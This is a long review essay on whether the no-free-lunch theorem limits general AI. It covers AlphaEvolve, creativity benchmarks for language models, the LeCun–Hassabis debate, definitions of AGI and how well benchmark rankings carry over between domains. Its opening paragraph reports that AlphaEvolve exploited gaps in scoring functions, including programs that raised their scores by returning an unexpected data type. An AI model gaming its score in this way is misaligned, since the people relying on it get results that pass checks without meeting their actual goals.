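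A careless scoring function can ruin a search. AlphaEvolve exploited gaps between the score and what people wanted, for example when the score tested a condition at only some points. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that raised their score by returning an unexpected type of data. The study covered 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. An AI assistant now drafts the starting program and the scoring function, but in internal tests both the user's first description and the assistant's draft were sometimes wrong. The mathematicians also kept revising their goals as results came in.

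The loop of rewriting, scoring and selecting carries over between domains, but people redo some of the other parts for each one. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, and they expect a traditional approach from scratch would take much longer. The method doesn't work where nobody can write a scoring function. Google DeepMind says it suits any problem whose solution can be described as an algorithm and checked automatically, which includes planning delivery routes but not writing most poems.

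AlphaEvolve also does not beat its rivals on every problem within its own domain. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Given equal budgets, the system also beat two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine. No one choice of language model is always best either. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only the strongest model sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheaper one, perhaps because the weaker model added variety.

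### The dispute about human creativity

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether creativity is one general ability or many separate ones. Loughran and O'Neill (2018) review the dispute in *Is Computational Creativity Domain General?* and say that opinion leans towards separate abilities. Questionnaires about creative achievement also suggest this. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) report in *AGC-Bench* that these questionnaires consistently show moderate correlations between fields such as writing, humour and science, along with a lot of variation specific to each field.

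John Baer argues that teachers should assume that creativity is specific to each domain, even if the question is open. A poet who practises on poems loses nothing if creativity turns out to be general, but one who practises general exercises, such as listing uses for a brick, has wasted the effort if it turns out to be specific. The argument is sound as long as practice within a domain takes no more effort than the general exercises.

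Jonathan Plucker and Ronald Beghetto argue that creativity is probably general but looks domain-specific, and that dwelling on the distinction isn't helpful. They warn that an approach that is too general can stay superficial, while one that is too narrow can leave people fixed on a single way of seeing a task. Both sides of the debate over whether creativity is general or specific can accept that a poet needs to know poetry, but they disagree about how much of creativity remains once that knowledge is set aside.

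Loughran and O'Neill asked the same question about computer systems and concluded that a yes or no would trivialise it. A programmer normally chose the domain before writing the system, and the system's goals, methods and test of success depended on that choice. They thought a system would need general intelligence, which no AI then had, to carry knowledge from one creative domain to another. General-purpose models have since removed the practical obstacle. One model now writes stories, jokes and code, so researchers can compare its performance across these domains.

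### Creativity tests for language models

The first large comparisons seem to contradict each other. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks in creative writing, logical reasoning and divergent thinking (producing many different ideas), and concluded that strength in one domain rarely carries over to another. Beaty and colleagues tested 83 newer models on 67 sets of tasks in six domains, including humour, storytelling and science. They found that a single factor explains 81.5 per cent of the variation in the models' domain scores, compared with about 17 per cent if the domains were unrelated.

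The results differ partly because Hou and colleagues compare individual measures, while Beaty and colleagues average each model's results within a domain. Individual measures are noisy and define novelty in different ways. One measures how surprising the turns of a story are, and another whether a program solves a problem differently from the known human solutions. Models that do well on the first tend to do slightly worse on the second, with a correlation of −0.25. But when we average each model's scores within a domain, using Hou and colleagues' table, the correlations between domains are between 0.62 and 0.68. These correlations are fairly strong, which weakens Hou and colleagues' conclusion.

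The choice of models matters as well. Seven of the 17 were large models that led in almost everything. Among the ten smaller ones, the correlation between writing and reasoning is −0.43. OLMo2-13B had the best writing score of the ten and the second-worst reasoning score. Ten models are too few for a firm estimate, but mixing weak and strong models can explain the change of sign. Any such mix will tend to show a general factor, whatever the individual tasks measure, just as the faster runners in a group of children aged five to fifteen are usually the better spellers, because they are older.

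Beaty and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing the part of each score that a test of abstract reasoning could predict, and one factor still explained 76.8 per cent of the variation. But the correction probably left much of the models' general capability in the scores, because the reasoning test accounts for only about 28 per cent of the differences in overall creativity scores, while a broader index of intelligence accounts for about 45 per cent. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) proposes a different measure, based on unusual prompts, but acknowledges that it can't separate creativity from general capability either. It adds that separating the two completely may be undesirable, since creative work has to be good as well as new, and quality depends on general skills.

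Even with a strong general factor, models can differ across domains in ways that matter to a user. No model led in all six of Beaty and colleagues' domains. Kimi K2.5 came first in problem solving but ranked outside the top five in every other domain. Someone who picks a model for jokes because it came first in problem solving would probably get a good model, but not the best one.

Beaty and colleagues also compared models with people on five tasks, such as finding new uses for objects and completing metaphors. They calculated a coefficient called alpha, which is higher when those who do well on one task also do well on the others. Alpha was 0.64 for 80 models and 0.42 for 201 people, implying average correlations between tasks of roughly 0.26 and 0.13. Creativity was therefore more general in the models than in the people, but not very general in either.

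The ranking also depended heavily on the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 14th of the 80 models on the broad benchmark and last on the five tasks, while the small model Ministral 8B rose from 69th to third. The two tests partly reward different things, since the five tasks favor unusual and varied answers and the broad benchmark uses many different measures. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) raise the same problem for advertising, warning that high scores on standard creativity tests may not fully predict how well a model answers a brand's brief.

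All these correlations compare one model with another. They don't show that practice in one domain improves performance in another, which is part of what the psychologists dispute, or that any particular technique works in both. Beaty and colleagues tested one simple technique by telling 18 models either to "be creative" or to "be effective" on the same five tasks. The first instruction raised the combined score by 1.4 standard deviations of the differences between the two conditions, about four times the effect of switching on step-by-step reasoning in a separate group of ten models. The score measured only novelty and variety, and the only check on quality was whether an answer was valid. The instruction is therefore a good general method for getting unusual answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether they were also better.

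## Whether the theorem rules out general intelligence

Some researchers use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is impossible. Definitions of AGI vary, but most people use the term for a machine that could do nearly all the intellectual work humans do. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, made this argument in a podcast interview, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes in *Response to Blake Richards* (2022). Richards said that no learning algorithm can outperform all others across all tasks, and that an AGI that is "literally good at anything" therefore cannot exist.

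### The argument step by step

The full argument has two parts. One concludes that general intelligence is impossible:

1. No algorithm outperforms all the others on every problem.
2. So no algorithm performs well on every problem.
3. A general intelligence would have to perform well on every problem.
4. Therefore general intelligence is impossible.

The other part answers people who say that by "general" they only mean "as broad as a human":

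5. Humans perform well on only a tiny share of all possible problems.
6. So a machine as broad as a human would not be general either, and the term is misleading.

Premise 1 is true, and one hardly needs the theorem to show it. For any objective function, some algorithm happens to try the best candidate first, and no algorithm can do that on every function.

Step 2 doesn't follow from this, since an algorithm that is never the best could still be good at everything. But the theorem for learning supports the step directly. Averaged over all targets, every learner gets half of the unseen yes/no labels right, so a learner that gets more than half right on some targets must get less than half right on others.

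Premise 3 is a definition, and no theorem can establish it. Richards recognised this, saying that the proof covers all possible tasks, including "really bizarre stuff" that nobody needs, and that no such proof exists for the tasks we care about. He still doubted that any one system would fold proteins, manage traffic, develop new materials and chat about a visit from your grandmother, but offered this as an intuition.

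### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving Meta, made the second part of the argument in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his remarks on a podcast. He said people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general," he said, "but it's simply an illusion." His example was chess, which he said humans play badly because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play.

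Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the distribution it is learning because of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. He also found it amazing that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

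Hassabis's concession is right, except that the theorem doesn't depend on the learner being finite. A learner with unlimited time and memory would need an inductive bias just as much.

Hassabis's point about Turing machines shows that a person or a model could carry out any procedure once they had it, but not that they could learn it from data. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks. The ability to approximate any function, which people often use to explain the networks' success, is not enough to explain it, because even histograms have that ability. Putnam's argument also implies that every learner that runs on a computer fails on some computable sequence, however much data it gets.

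LeCun's chess example has a different problem. It shows that humans play worse than computers, which is about their skill at one task, not how many tasks they can learn. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used chess to make nearly the opposite point in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They observed that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

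### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

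For an agent π and an environment μ, let V(π, μ) be the total reward the agent can expect, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. The agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. An environment with a 20-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description.

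Legg and Hutter point out that their measure of intelligence could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. With unequal weights, the no-free-lunch theorem no longer implies that all agents tie. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the idealised agent AIXI scores highest, and that the measure is only a theoretical definition that can't be used directly to evaluate real agents. The scores depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, and Hibbard shows in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of language.

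Universal intelligence is thus a matter of degree. An agent can have some of it without succeeding in every environment, so even this very broad notion doesn't require what the theorem rules out.

### The case against AGI as a goal

Two months after the exchange, LeCun and three co-authors set out the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject definitions that cover every computable task as infeasible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. They reject definitions based on human abilities as inconsistent, because they hold that humans are not general. Hassabis's definition, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", fails on that ground. They say OpenAI's definition, which refers to most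 economically valuable work, can't be assessed because the set of tasks keeps growing.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence doesn't require an agent to be strong in all computable environments, though it has been classed as infeasible on the grounds that no finite system could be. The definition's weights add up to a finite total, so some finite set of environments carries 99 per cent of the weight. An agent could do well in that set and score highly with no ability at all in the infinitely many others.

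The charge of inconsistency is mainly about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues expect this objection and reply that words matter when they describe the goal of a whole field. If researchers think humans are general, they may settle for imitating humans and overlook useful tasks that humans can't do. That is a reasonable argument for a different name, but it doesn't show that a machine with human breadth is impossible. LeCun expects machines that most people would call AGI. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, an online discussion of his views, quotes him as expecting them to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent".

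Goldfeder and colleagues also answer Hassabis, arguing that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. In their view, people believe their intelligence is general only because they cannot see what they are unable to do.

The counting is correct. A panel of 60 lights, each on or off, has 2⁶⁰ possible patterns. Writing down an arbitrary function that answers yes or no to every pattern therefore takes 2⁶⁰ bits, or about a million trillion. A memory of ten thousand trillion bits would hold less than one per cent of that.

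A computer that stored one bit in every atom on Earth could still represent almost none of the possible functions of 200 on/off lights. If we measure generality by the share of functions a system can represent, a thermostat, a person and a planet-sized computer all score practically zero. Nearly all the functions they miss are tables of answers with no pattern. This measure shows that humans are not universal, though Hassabis had not claimed they were, and it doesn't show that they are narrow across the tasks people want machines to do.

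### Limited energy is a different argument

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the theorem, then restate the point in terms of energy. If one system spends a finite amount of energy on a finite set of tasks and another spreads the same amount over infinitely many, the second system's energy per task approaches zero, so the specialist should perform better.

The energy argument is separate from the theorem, which doesn't account for the resources that computing uses and would hold even if energy were unlimited. The theorem implies that a specialist and a generalist perform equally well when averaged over all problems, while the energy argument implies that the specialist is better at its own tasks.

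An example with predictors shows how much the two arguments differ. Suppose a predictor gives half its starting weight to even odds and divides the other half equally among 1,000 specialised predictors. By Sterkenburg's bound for mixtures, its total log loss on any sequence is at most one bit more than that of even odds, and at most 11 bits more than that of the best specialist. Eleven bits is very little over a million yes/no predictions, where always giving even odds has a total log loss of a million bits. The mixture therefore comes close to each of the 1,000 specialists, whereas Richards said that a true jack of all trades would be mediocre at everything. Its main drawback is the computing it needs, because it has to run all 1,000 specialists at every step.

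The energy argument therefore has to be judged on its own. Its weak point is the assumption that every task needs its own share of energy. A child who learns long multiplication can multiply infinitely many pairs of numbers without dividing effort among them beforehand. The argument works only to the extent that tasks have little in common.

Suppose two tasks each need 10 units of capacity, and 4 of those units can serve both. A system with 10 units can do one task fully but not both. A system with 16 units can do both as well as two specialists with 10 units each. So whether breadth is a handicap depends on how much the tasks overlap and how much capacity is available. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and cite negative transfer as the risk when the tasks don't.

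Another of their arguments about computation is that planning is intractable in the worst case, so there is no reason to expect broad competence to require little computing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, explains why such results can mislead. Predicting the lowest-energy shape of a protein is, roughly speaking, NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But this only implies that some proteins never reach their lowest-energy shape, and living things use proteins that fold reliably. We can't infer from the worst cases how much computing it would take to handle a wide range of ordinary ones.

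### Folding proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues sum up their position by saying that we should use different AI systems to fold proteins and to fold laundry. They argue that a system that does both is unlikely to match a specialist at either, and cite the no-free-lunch theorem in support.

The theorem doesn't show that a system that predicts protein shapes well must be bad at folding laundry. In the counting proof for learning, the gains and losses balance within each group of targets that fit the same training data. The system's good predictions are therefore offset by bad ones in hypothetical worlds where the known proteins have the same shapes but new ones fold differently. The theorem forces a trade-off only between problems that the learner can't distinguish using its data, and proteins and laundry are easy to distinguish.

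We could build a system that passes every protein to a protein specialist and every shirt to a laundry specialist. It would be a single algorithm, as good as each specialist at its own task. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system could match the specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different inputs to different parts of a network. This exception weakens the slogan considerably, because it makes the slogan a claim about how engineers should build a system rather than about what one system can do.

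Their evidence is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that greatly improved protein structure prediction through task-specific training and design. AlphaFold is good evidence that focusing on one problem can work well, but it doesn't show how a broader system with the same resources would have done.

In one sense, no generalist can beat the best specialist, because a broad system that was the best at folding proteins on a given budget would also be the best protein system on that budget. The useful question is how much worse a system gets at folding proteins when it also has to learn to do laundry, and this can't be answered from either the theorem or AlphaFold.

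Byrnes had already replied to a similar claim by Richards. He wrote that if an AI were as general as a very competent person and didn't know how to fold proteins, it would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would read papers and textbooks and try to invent it. Although folding proteins and directing traffic have almost nothing in common, designing and building a system for one has a lot in common with doing so for the other. Richards had also asked whether a society of specialists that call on one another would count as an AGI, and Byrnes answered that it absolutely would.

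The theorem that Ebtekar and colleagues published in September 2026 puts this reply in mathematical form. A specialist's advantage over universal induction depends on information that the general learner lacks. If the general learner can download the specialist's code, it has that information too. But universal induction assumes unlimited computing power, and Ebtekar and colleagues recommend it as a target for real systems mainly when those systems have far more computing power than the specialist. Their result therefore counters the claim that a general learner must predict worse, but it doesn't refute the energy argument.

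### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills, which they think is easier to assess than an endless list of abilities.

Learning speed is sensible to measure, but the theorem still applies. If we weight all targets equally, no learner adapts on average, however many examples it sees. One system can adapt faster than another only over a particular set of tasks with particular weights. If one system learns languages in a day and games in a month, and another does the reverse, we can't say which adapts faster overall until we know how much weight each task gets.

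Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks to those with "utility", but they don't define that word and call its exact definition "largely orthogonal" to their argument. But the definition matters, because the choice of useful tasks can decide which system performs best. Their proposal therefore has the same gap that they criticise in definitions of AGI.

We also need to know how good the system has to become. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, and another that explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. The first has the higher total until turn 640, and the second leads after that. Universal intelligence accounts for learning speed, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards along the way. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out the computing power an agent uses. They argue that a rat with human abilities would not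 be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

Prior experience also makes adaptation hard to measure, because a model whose training data already cover a task will seem to adapt to it instantly. François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider the closest to theirs, accounts for this by measuring how efficiently a system learns relative to what it already knew and had experienced.

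### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026) argues more carefully in *The Relativity of AGI* that, because all learners perform equally well on average over all possible targets, "can learn anything" has no meaning until someone specifies a distribution of tasks. He considers claims about AGI that don't specify one undefined rather than false.

His own definition depends on a family of tasks, a distribution μ over them, a measure of performance Π and a budget B for resources such as computing, memory and time. The condition for breadth is

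P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where τ is a task drawn from μ, A is the agent, θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of tasks it may fail. With a pass mark of 70 per cent and δ = 0.05, the agent has to score at least 70 per cent on at least 95 per cent of tasks. There are eight further conditions, which include learning new tasks quickly, benefiting from earlier tasks, and coping with small changes.

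Majumdar then proves that the same agent can qualify under one distribution and fail under another by comparing a distribution that contains only a task the agent does well with one that contains only a task it does badly. The proof is correct, but it reveals a weakness in the definition. A chess program meets the condition for breadth if every task in μ is a game of chess. We would still have to say how varied the tasks must be before calling the agent general.

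He also describes AGI as fragile, saying that an "arbitrarily small" shift in the distribution can make an agent fail. His theorem is weaker, because it requires moving more than δ of the weight onto a task the agent fails. A tiny shift is enough only if the agent already fails as many tasks as it is allowed to. If an agent fails 1 per cent of tasks and is allowed to fail up to 5 per cent, just over 4 per cent of the weight has to move before it stops qualifying as AGI.

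He also shows that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it meets the definition. This follows from Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs can determine about other programs, and is unrelated to no free lunch. It doesn't hold in the simplest case, where there are finitely many tasks and the budget limits running time, because we can run the agent on every task and work out the answer.

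Majumdar concludes that predicting when AGI will arrive is a "category error", but that is true only of predictions that leave the tasks unspecified. A prediction that names the tasks, the pass mark and the budget can turn out right or wrong. Such a specification can be extremely broad, as in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, where the weights are a choice of how much each environment counts.

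### Whether the theorem is irrelevant to AI risk

The impossibility argument matters to people who work on AI safety because some people have used it to dismiss worries about AGI, as AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* explains. The usual reply is that the theorem holds only over the set of all possible problems, and our universe has far more order than that set.

Yudkowsky adds that if the theorem ruled out machine intelligence in general, it would also rule out human intelligence, because the brain is a physical system. People can do science, so no such theorem can rule out a system that works at least as well as a human brain.

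Byrnes goes further in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, writing that the theorem has "basically nothing to do with AGI". He imagines a single AI that does everything the world's researchers do, then lets each part of it think 1,000 times faster and copy itself at will. All of this is compatible with the theorem. He attributes the confusion to two senses of the word "general". It allows exceptions in "Boston generally has nice weather" but not in "a general proof", and he uses the first sense when he talks about AGI.

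These replies defeat the impossibility argument. A single algorithm that achieves general intelligence is enough to show that it is possible, and the human brain is an example at the human level. The brain is not evidence that the much more powerful AI Byrnes imagines can exist, so he needs other arguments for that, such as the speed of computer chips. But the theorem gives no reason to doubt that such an AI is possible.

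The theorem still matters for how to build a general intelligence, because knowing that the universe is orderly doesn't tell an engineer which learner suits it. But the theorem doesn't make a powerful AI safe or limit the harm it could do. It only implies that the AI would do badly on some problems, and these could all be problems that never come up.

### What would count as evidence

Experiments can test the claims people have attached to the theorem, though not the theorem itself. One is the claim that breadth hurts performance. If it does, a system trained on several domains should do worse in each than a specialist with the same training budget, and the gap should persist as budgets grow. If the gap shrinks towards zero, or learning one domain makes the next easier to learn, that counts against the claim. Language models overtook dedicated robot controllers in Playground's 2026 index,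 which favours breadth, but the index compares finished systems and doesn't equalise their training budgets.

LeCun's view that human generality is an illusion would gain support from tasks that machines learn easily but people cannot learn at all, despite simple rules and plenty of examples. The fact that people play chess worse than computers is weak evidence for his view, because people do learn chess. Hassabis's view would gain support if people or general-purpose models could learn newly invented tasks that have little in common with anything in their past.

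It also helps to decide beforehand what counts as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports on the dispute as it continued in 2026, when Hassabis said AGI was possible within five years. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called the current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. In 2026 he did not, partly because they could not yet learn from experience.

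## What tests of a domain-specific system show

Developers usually support a domain-specific system with a table of test results. Wolpert and Macready warned against generalising from a few sample problems. In an example of Wolpert's, Professors Smith and Jones compete by submitting algorithms, and a long run of wins for Smith is no reason in itself to expect another. Wolpert adds that if each professor submits the same algorithm every time, the contest is an ordinary benchmark comparison. Such a comparison therefore supports a claim about new problems only with an added assumption.

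### When a record is informative

We usually assume that the test problems and future problems are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose Smith's algorithm beats Jones's on 70 of 100 test problems. Under this assumption, we can be 95 per cent confident that it wins on more than about 61 per cent of the problems in that distribution. If the two algorithms were equally good, Smith's would do this well in only about one in 25,000 such tests.

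Testers can draw a fair sample of a domain without knowing P(f), its distribution of problems. A courier firm, for example, can pick 100 of last month's rounds at random, even though it could never write down P(f).

The assumption fails if someone chooses the test problems because Smith's algorithm does well on them. It also fails if the work changes, as when the firm tests route planners on city rounds and then starts delivering to farms in the valleys. More test problems don't help in either case, since even a thousand city rounds would give the firm a very precise estimate of how well the planner works in the city, but not of how well it works on the farm routes.

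### Random search as a baseline

A win rate also depends on the opponent. In Theorems 5 to 7 of their 1997 paper, Wolpert and Macready give three benchmarks for judging a search algorithm without choosing an opponent. They state the benchmarks for finding the lowest cost, but the benchmarks work equally well for finding the highest score.

Theorem 5 averages over every objective function. If ω is the share of possible scores that fall below a target, the probability that all m tries miss the target is ω^m, whichever algorithm we use. We used this formula to calculate the baker's 67 per cent chance of a perfect loaf in five tries. If there are many possible scores, the best of m tries falls short of the top score by an average of 1/(m + 1) of the range, or about 2 per cent after 50 tries.

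Theorem 6 gives the performance of random search on the particular function at hand. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are good, and random search has 50 tries. The first try misses with probability 990/1,000, the second with probability 989/999, and so on, so the probability of missing all ten is

990/1,000 × 989/999 × … × 941/951 ≈ 0.597.

Random search therefore finds a good candidate within 50 tries about 40 per cent of the time, so a single report that a method did the same is weak evidence that the method works. Success on eight out of ten such problems would be much better evidence, because random search does that well only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

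Theorem 7 applies to a single fixed function and all deterministic algorithms. The share of those algorithms that miss every good candidate is also 59.7 per cent. A method that succeeds on this problem is therefore in the top 40 per cent of all algorithms, but most algorithms are absurd. Wolpert and Macready say that doing worse than half of all algorithms is "hardly a stirring endorsement".

An algorithm can beat one of the baselines from Theorems 5 and 6 and fall short of the other. Suppose the possible scores run from 1 to 100 and a good candidate is one that scores at least 99. Averaged over all functions, every algorithm finds a good candidate in 50 tries with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. On a function with only ten good candidates, an algorithm that succeeds half the time is below that average but clearly better than random search. Wolpert and Macready write that one would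 be "hard pressed indeed" to call an algorithm well suited to a function if it doesn't beat the average over all functions. Random search on the same problem is the fairer baseline, because the average over all functions is too strict where good candidates are rare and too lenient where they are common.

Developers rarely know how many good candidates a real problem has, but they can still compare a method with random search by running both for the same number of tries. Wolpert and Macready also suggest making this comparison throughout a run. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are better than the best so far, random search needs roughly 50 more tries to find one, so a method that needs ten is well ahead. If its lead disappears later in the run, the method may be good at finding the right region but poor at refining a solution.

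### Why the number of domains matters

When the aim is to learn whether a method works in untested domains, each tested domain counts as one observation, however many questions it contains.

Suppose a method beats its baseline in five out of five domains, drawn at random from all the domains of interest. If its true win rate across domains is p, the probability of five wins is p⁵, which is below 5 per cent only if p is below 0.549. So at 95 per cent confidence, five wins in five support only a win rate above about 55 per cent. Supporting a win rate above 90 per cent would require 29 wins in 29 domains.

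Adding more questions per domain makes the estimate of a method's average advantage more precise, but only up to a point. Suppose the method's true advantage varies between domains with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the result on a single question varies with a standard deviation of 50 points. With D domains and N questions in total, the standard error of the average advantage is √(10²/D + 50²/N) points.

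| Test | Total questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 domains, 100 questions each | 500 | 5.0 points |
| 5 domains, 10,000 questions each | 50,000 | 4.5 points |
| 20 domains, 25 questions each | 500 | 3.2 points |

Spreading 500 questions over 20 domains instead of five reduces the error by more than a third, whereas increasing the number of questions to 50,000 within the same five domains reduces it by only a tenth.

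These calculations assume that the domains are a random sample, which they rarely are. Developers use the benchmarks that exist, and several may cover nearly the same domain. The weights can also be arbitrary. According to *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), the subjects in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, contain between 91 and 1,534 questions. If every question counts equally, the largest subject gets about 17 times the weight of the smallest, though few users would choose that weighting.

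### How far one score predicts another

Language models provide the most evidence about prediction across domains, because researchers test the same models on dozens of benchmarks. Correlations between models' scores in different MMLU subjects range from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916, so a model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others. But all the subjects use the same multiple-choice format, and part of the correlation may come from skill at that format.

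Agreement is lower between separate benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with a single factor explaining 75 per cent of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

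As with the creativity tests, part of this agreement comes from mixing weak and strong models. Someone choosing a model usually compares only a few of the best. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 across all models. If we narrow the group until scores on the first test vary half as much, the correlation falls to about 0.55. A general ranking is therefore better for ruling out weak models than for choosing between strong ones.

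A general index can also be a poor guide to a model's ability in a particular domain. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's general-purpose models have consistently been better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores suggest. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since it was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.

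### Why the scores go together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything.

Both explanations fit the existing scores, but they imply different results in a domain that no developer has worked on. A model's general score should predict how well it does there if the deep explanation is right, but may not if the contingent one is. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that isn't in their training data, but nobody outside the companies knows what that data contains.

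Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found a way to reduce this problem. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, they compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They first tested the models as released. Then they trained every model on the same examples from each benchmark, which produced 1,464 new models, and tested those.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after training. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76 per cent of pairs before training and 88 per cent after it. Between medicine and language understanding, tau rose from 0.41 to 0.72. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of only 0.55 with each other before training, which rose to 0.84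 after it.

Much of the original disagreement therefore came from differences in how well the models were prepared for each test. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so some of the agreement reflects large models beating small ones. But the range was the same before and after training, so size alone can't explain the rise in agreement. The result gives some support to the deep explanation, at least for small models on fairly simple benchmarks.

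Rankings from other domains are more reliable for someone who plans to train a model on data from their own domain than for someone who will use the model as released, provided the ranked models were equally prepared.

*CoEval* (2026) concludes, less encouragingly, that rankings are specific to each domain and that a general leaderboard is misleading. It ranked six models on mathematics problems, explaining code, clinical reasoning and legal analysis, and found an average tau between domains of only 0.19, and −0.41 between code and mathematics. But the study used only 25 questions per domain, and with six models, two unrelated rankings quite often have a tau at least as far from zero as −0.41, since tau's standard deviation is then about 0.35. The study is a reason to test models in one's own domain, but it doesn't establish that rankings in these four domains differ so much.

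### When the models change

A test can also stop being informative once several models answer nearly every question correctly, because their scores no longer show which is best. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of this in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

The paper examines whether how a model solves easy problems can predict how well it does on hard ones. The researchers gave a language model pairs of correct solutions by different models and asked it to judge which showed more ability. They then used older models, whose performance on the hard problems they already knew, to turn these judgments into predictions for 16 newer models. A baseline that gave every newer model the average ability of the older ones had 5.3 times as much prediction error.

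The method was much less reliable when new models worked differently from earlier ones. When the researchers applied it to earlier periods, it underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025, because they had calibrated it on models of a different kind. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods. So to predict how a new system will perform, an evaluator needs both the system and the problems to resemble earlier ones.

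### Medical exams and medical advice

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84 to 90 per cent on tests of knowledge but only 45 to 69 per cent on tests of practice. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are a misleading measure of clinical readiness.

This gap is weak evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right. The two groups of benchmarks contain different questions and use different marking schemes, and doctors might also score lower on the practice tests. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes more generally that accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar data sets. For image classifiers, the order of the models usually did. The ranking was the same even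 when researchers trained the main ImageNet models from scratch on ImageNot, a data set built to be as unlike the standard ImageNet collection as possible.

Rankings of language models agree less well, even within medicine. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) compared its ranking of models on medical questions with their rankings on other medical tests. Tau was 0.73 for a broad set of medical tasks (6 models), 0.55 for a test of health conversations (8 models) and 0.34 for a test of generating medical text (14 models). The exact figures are uncertain because each comparison included so few models.

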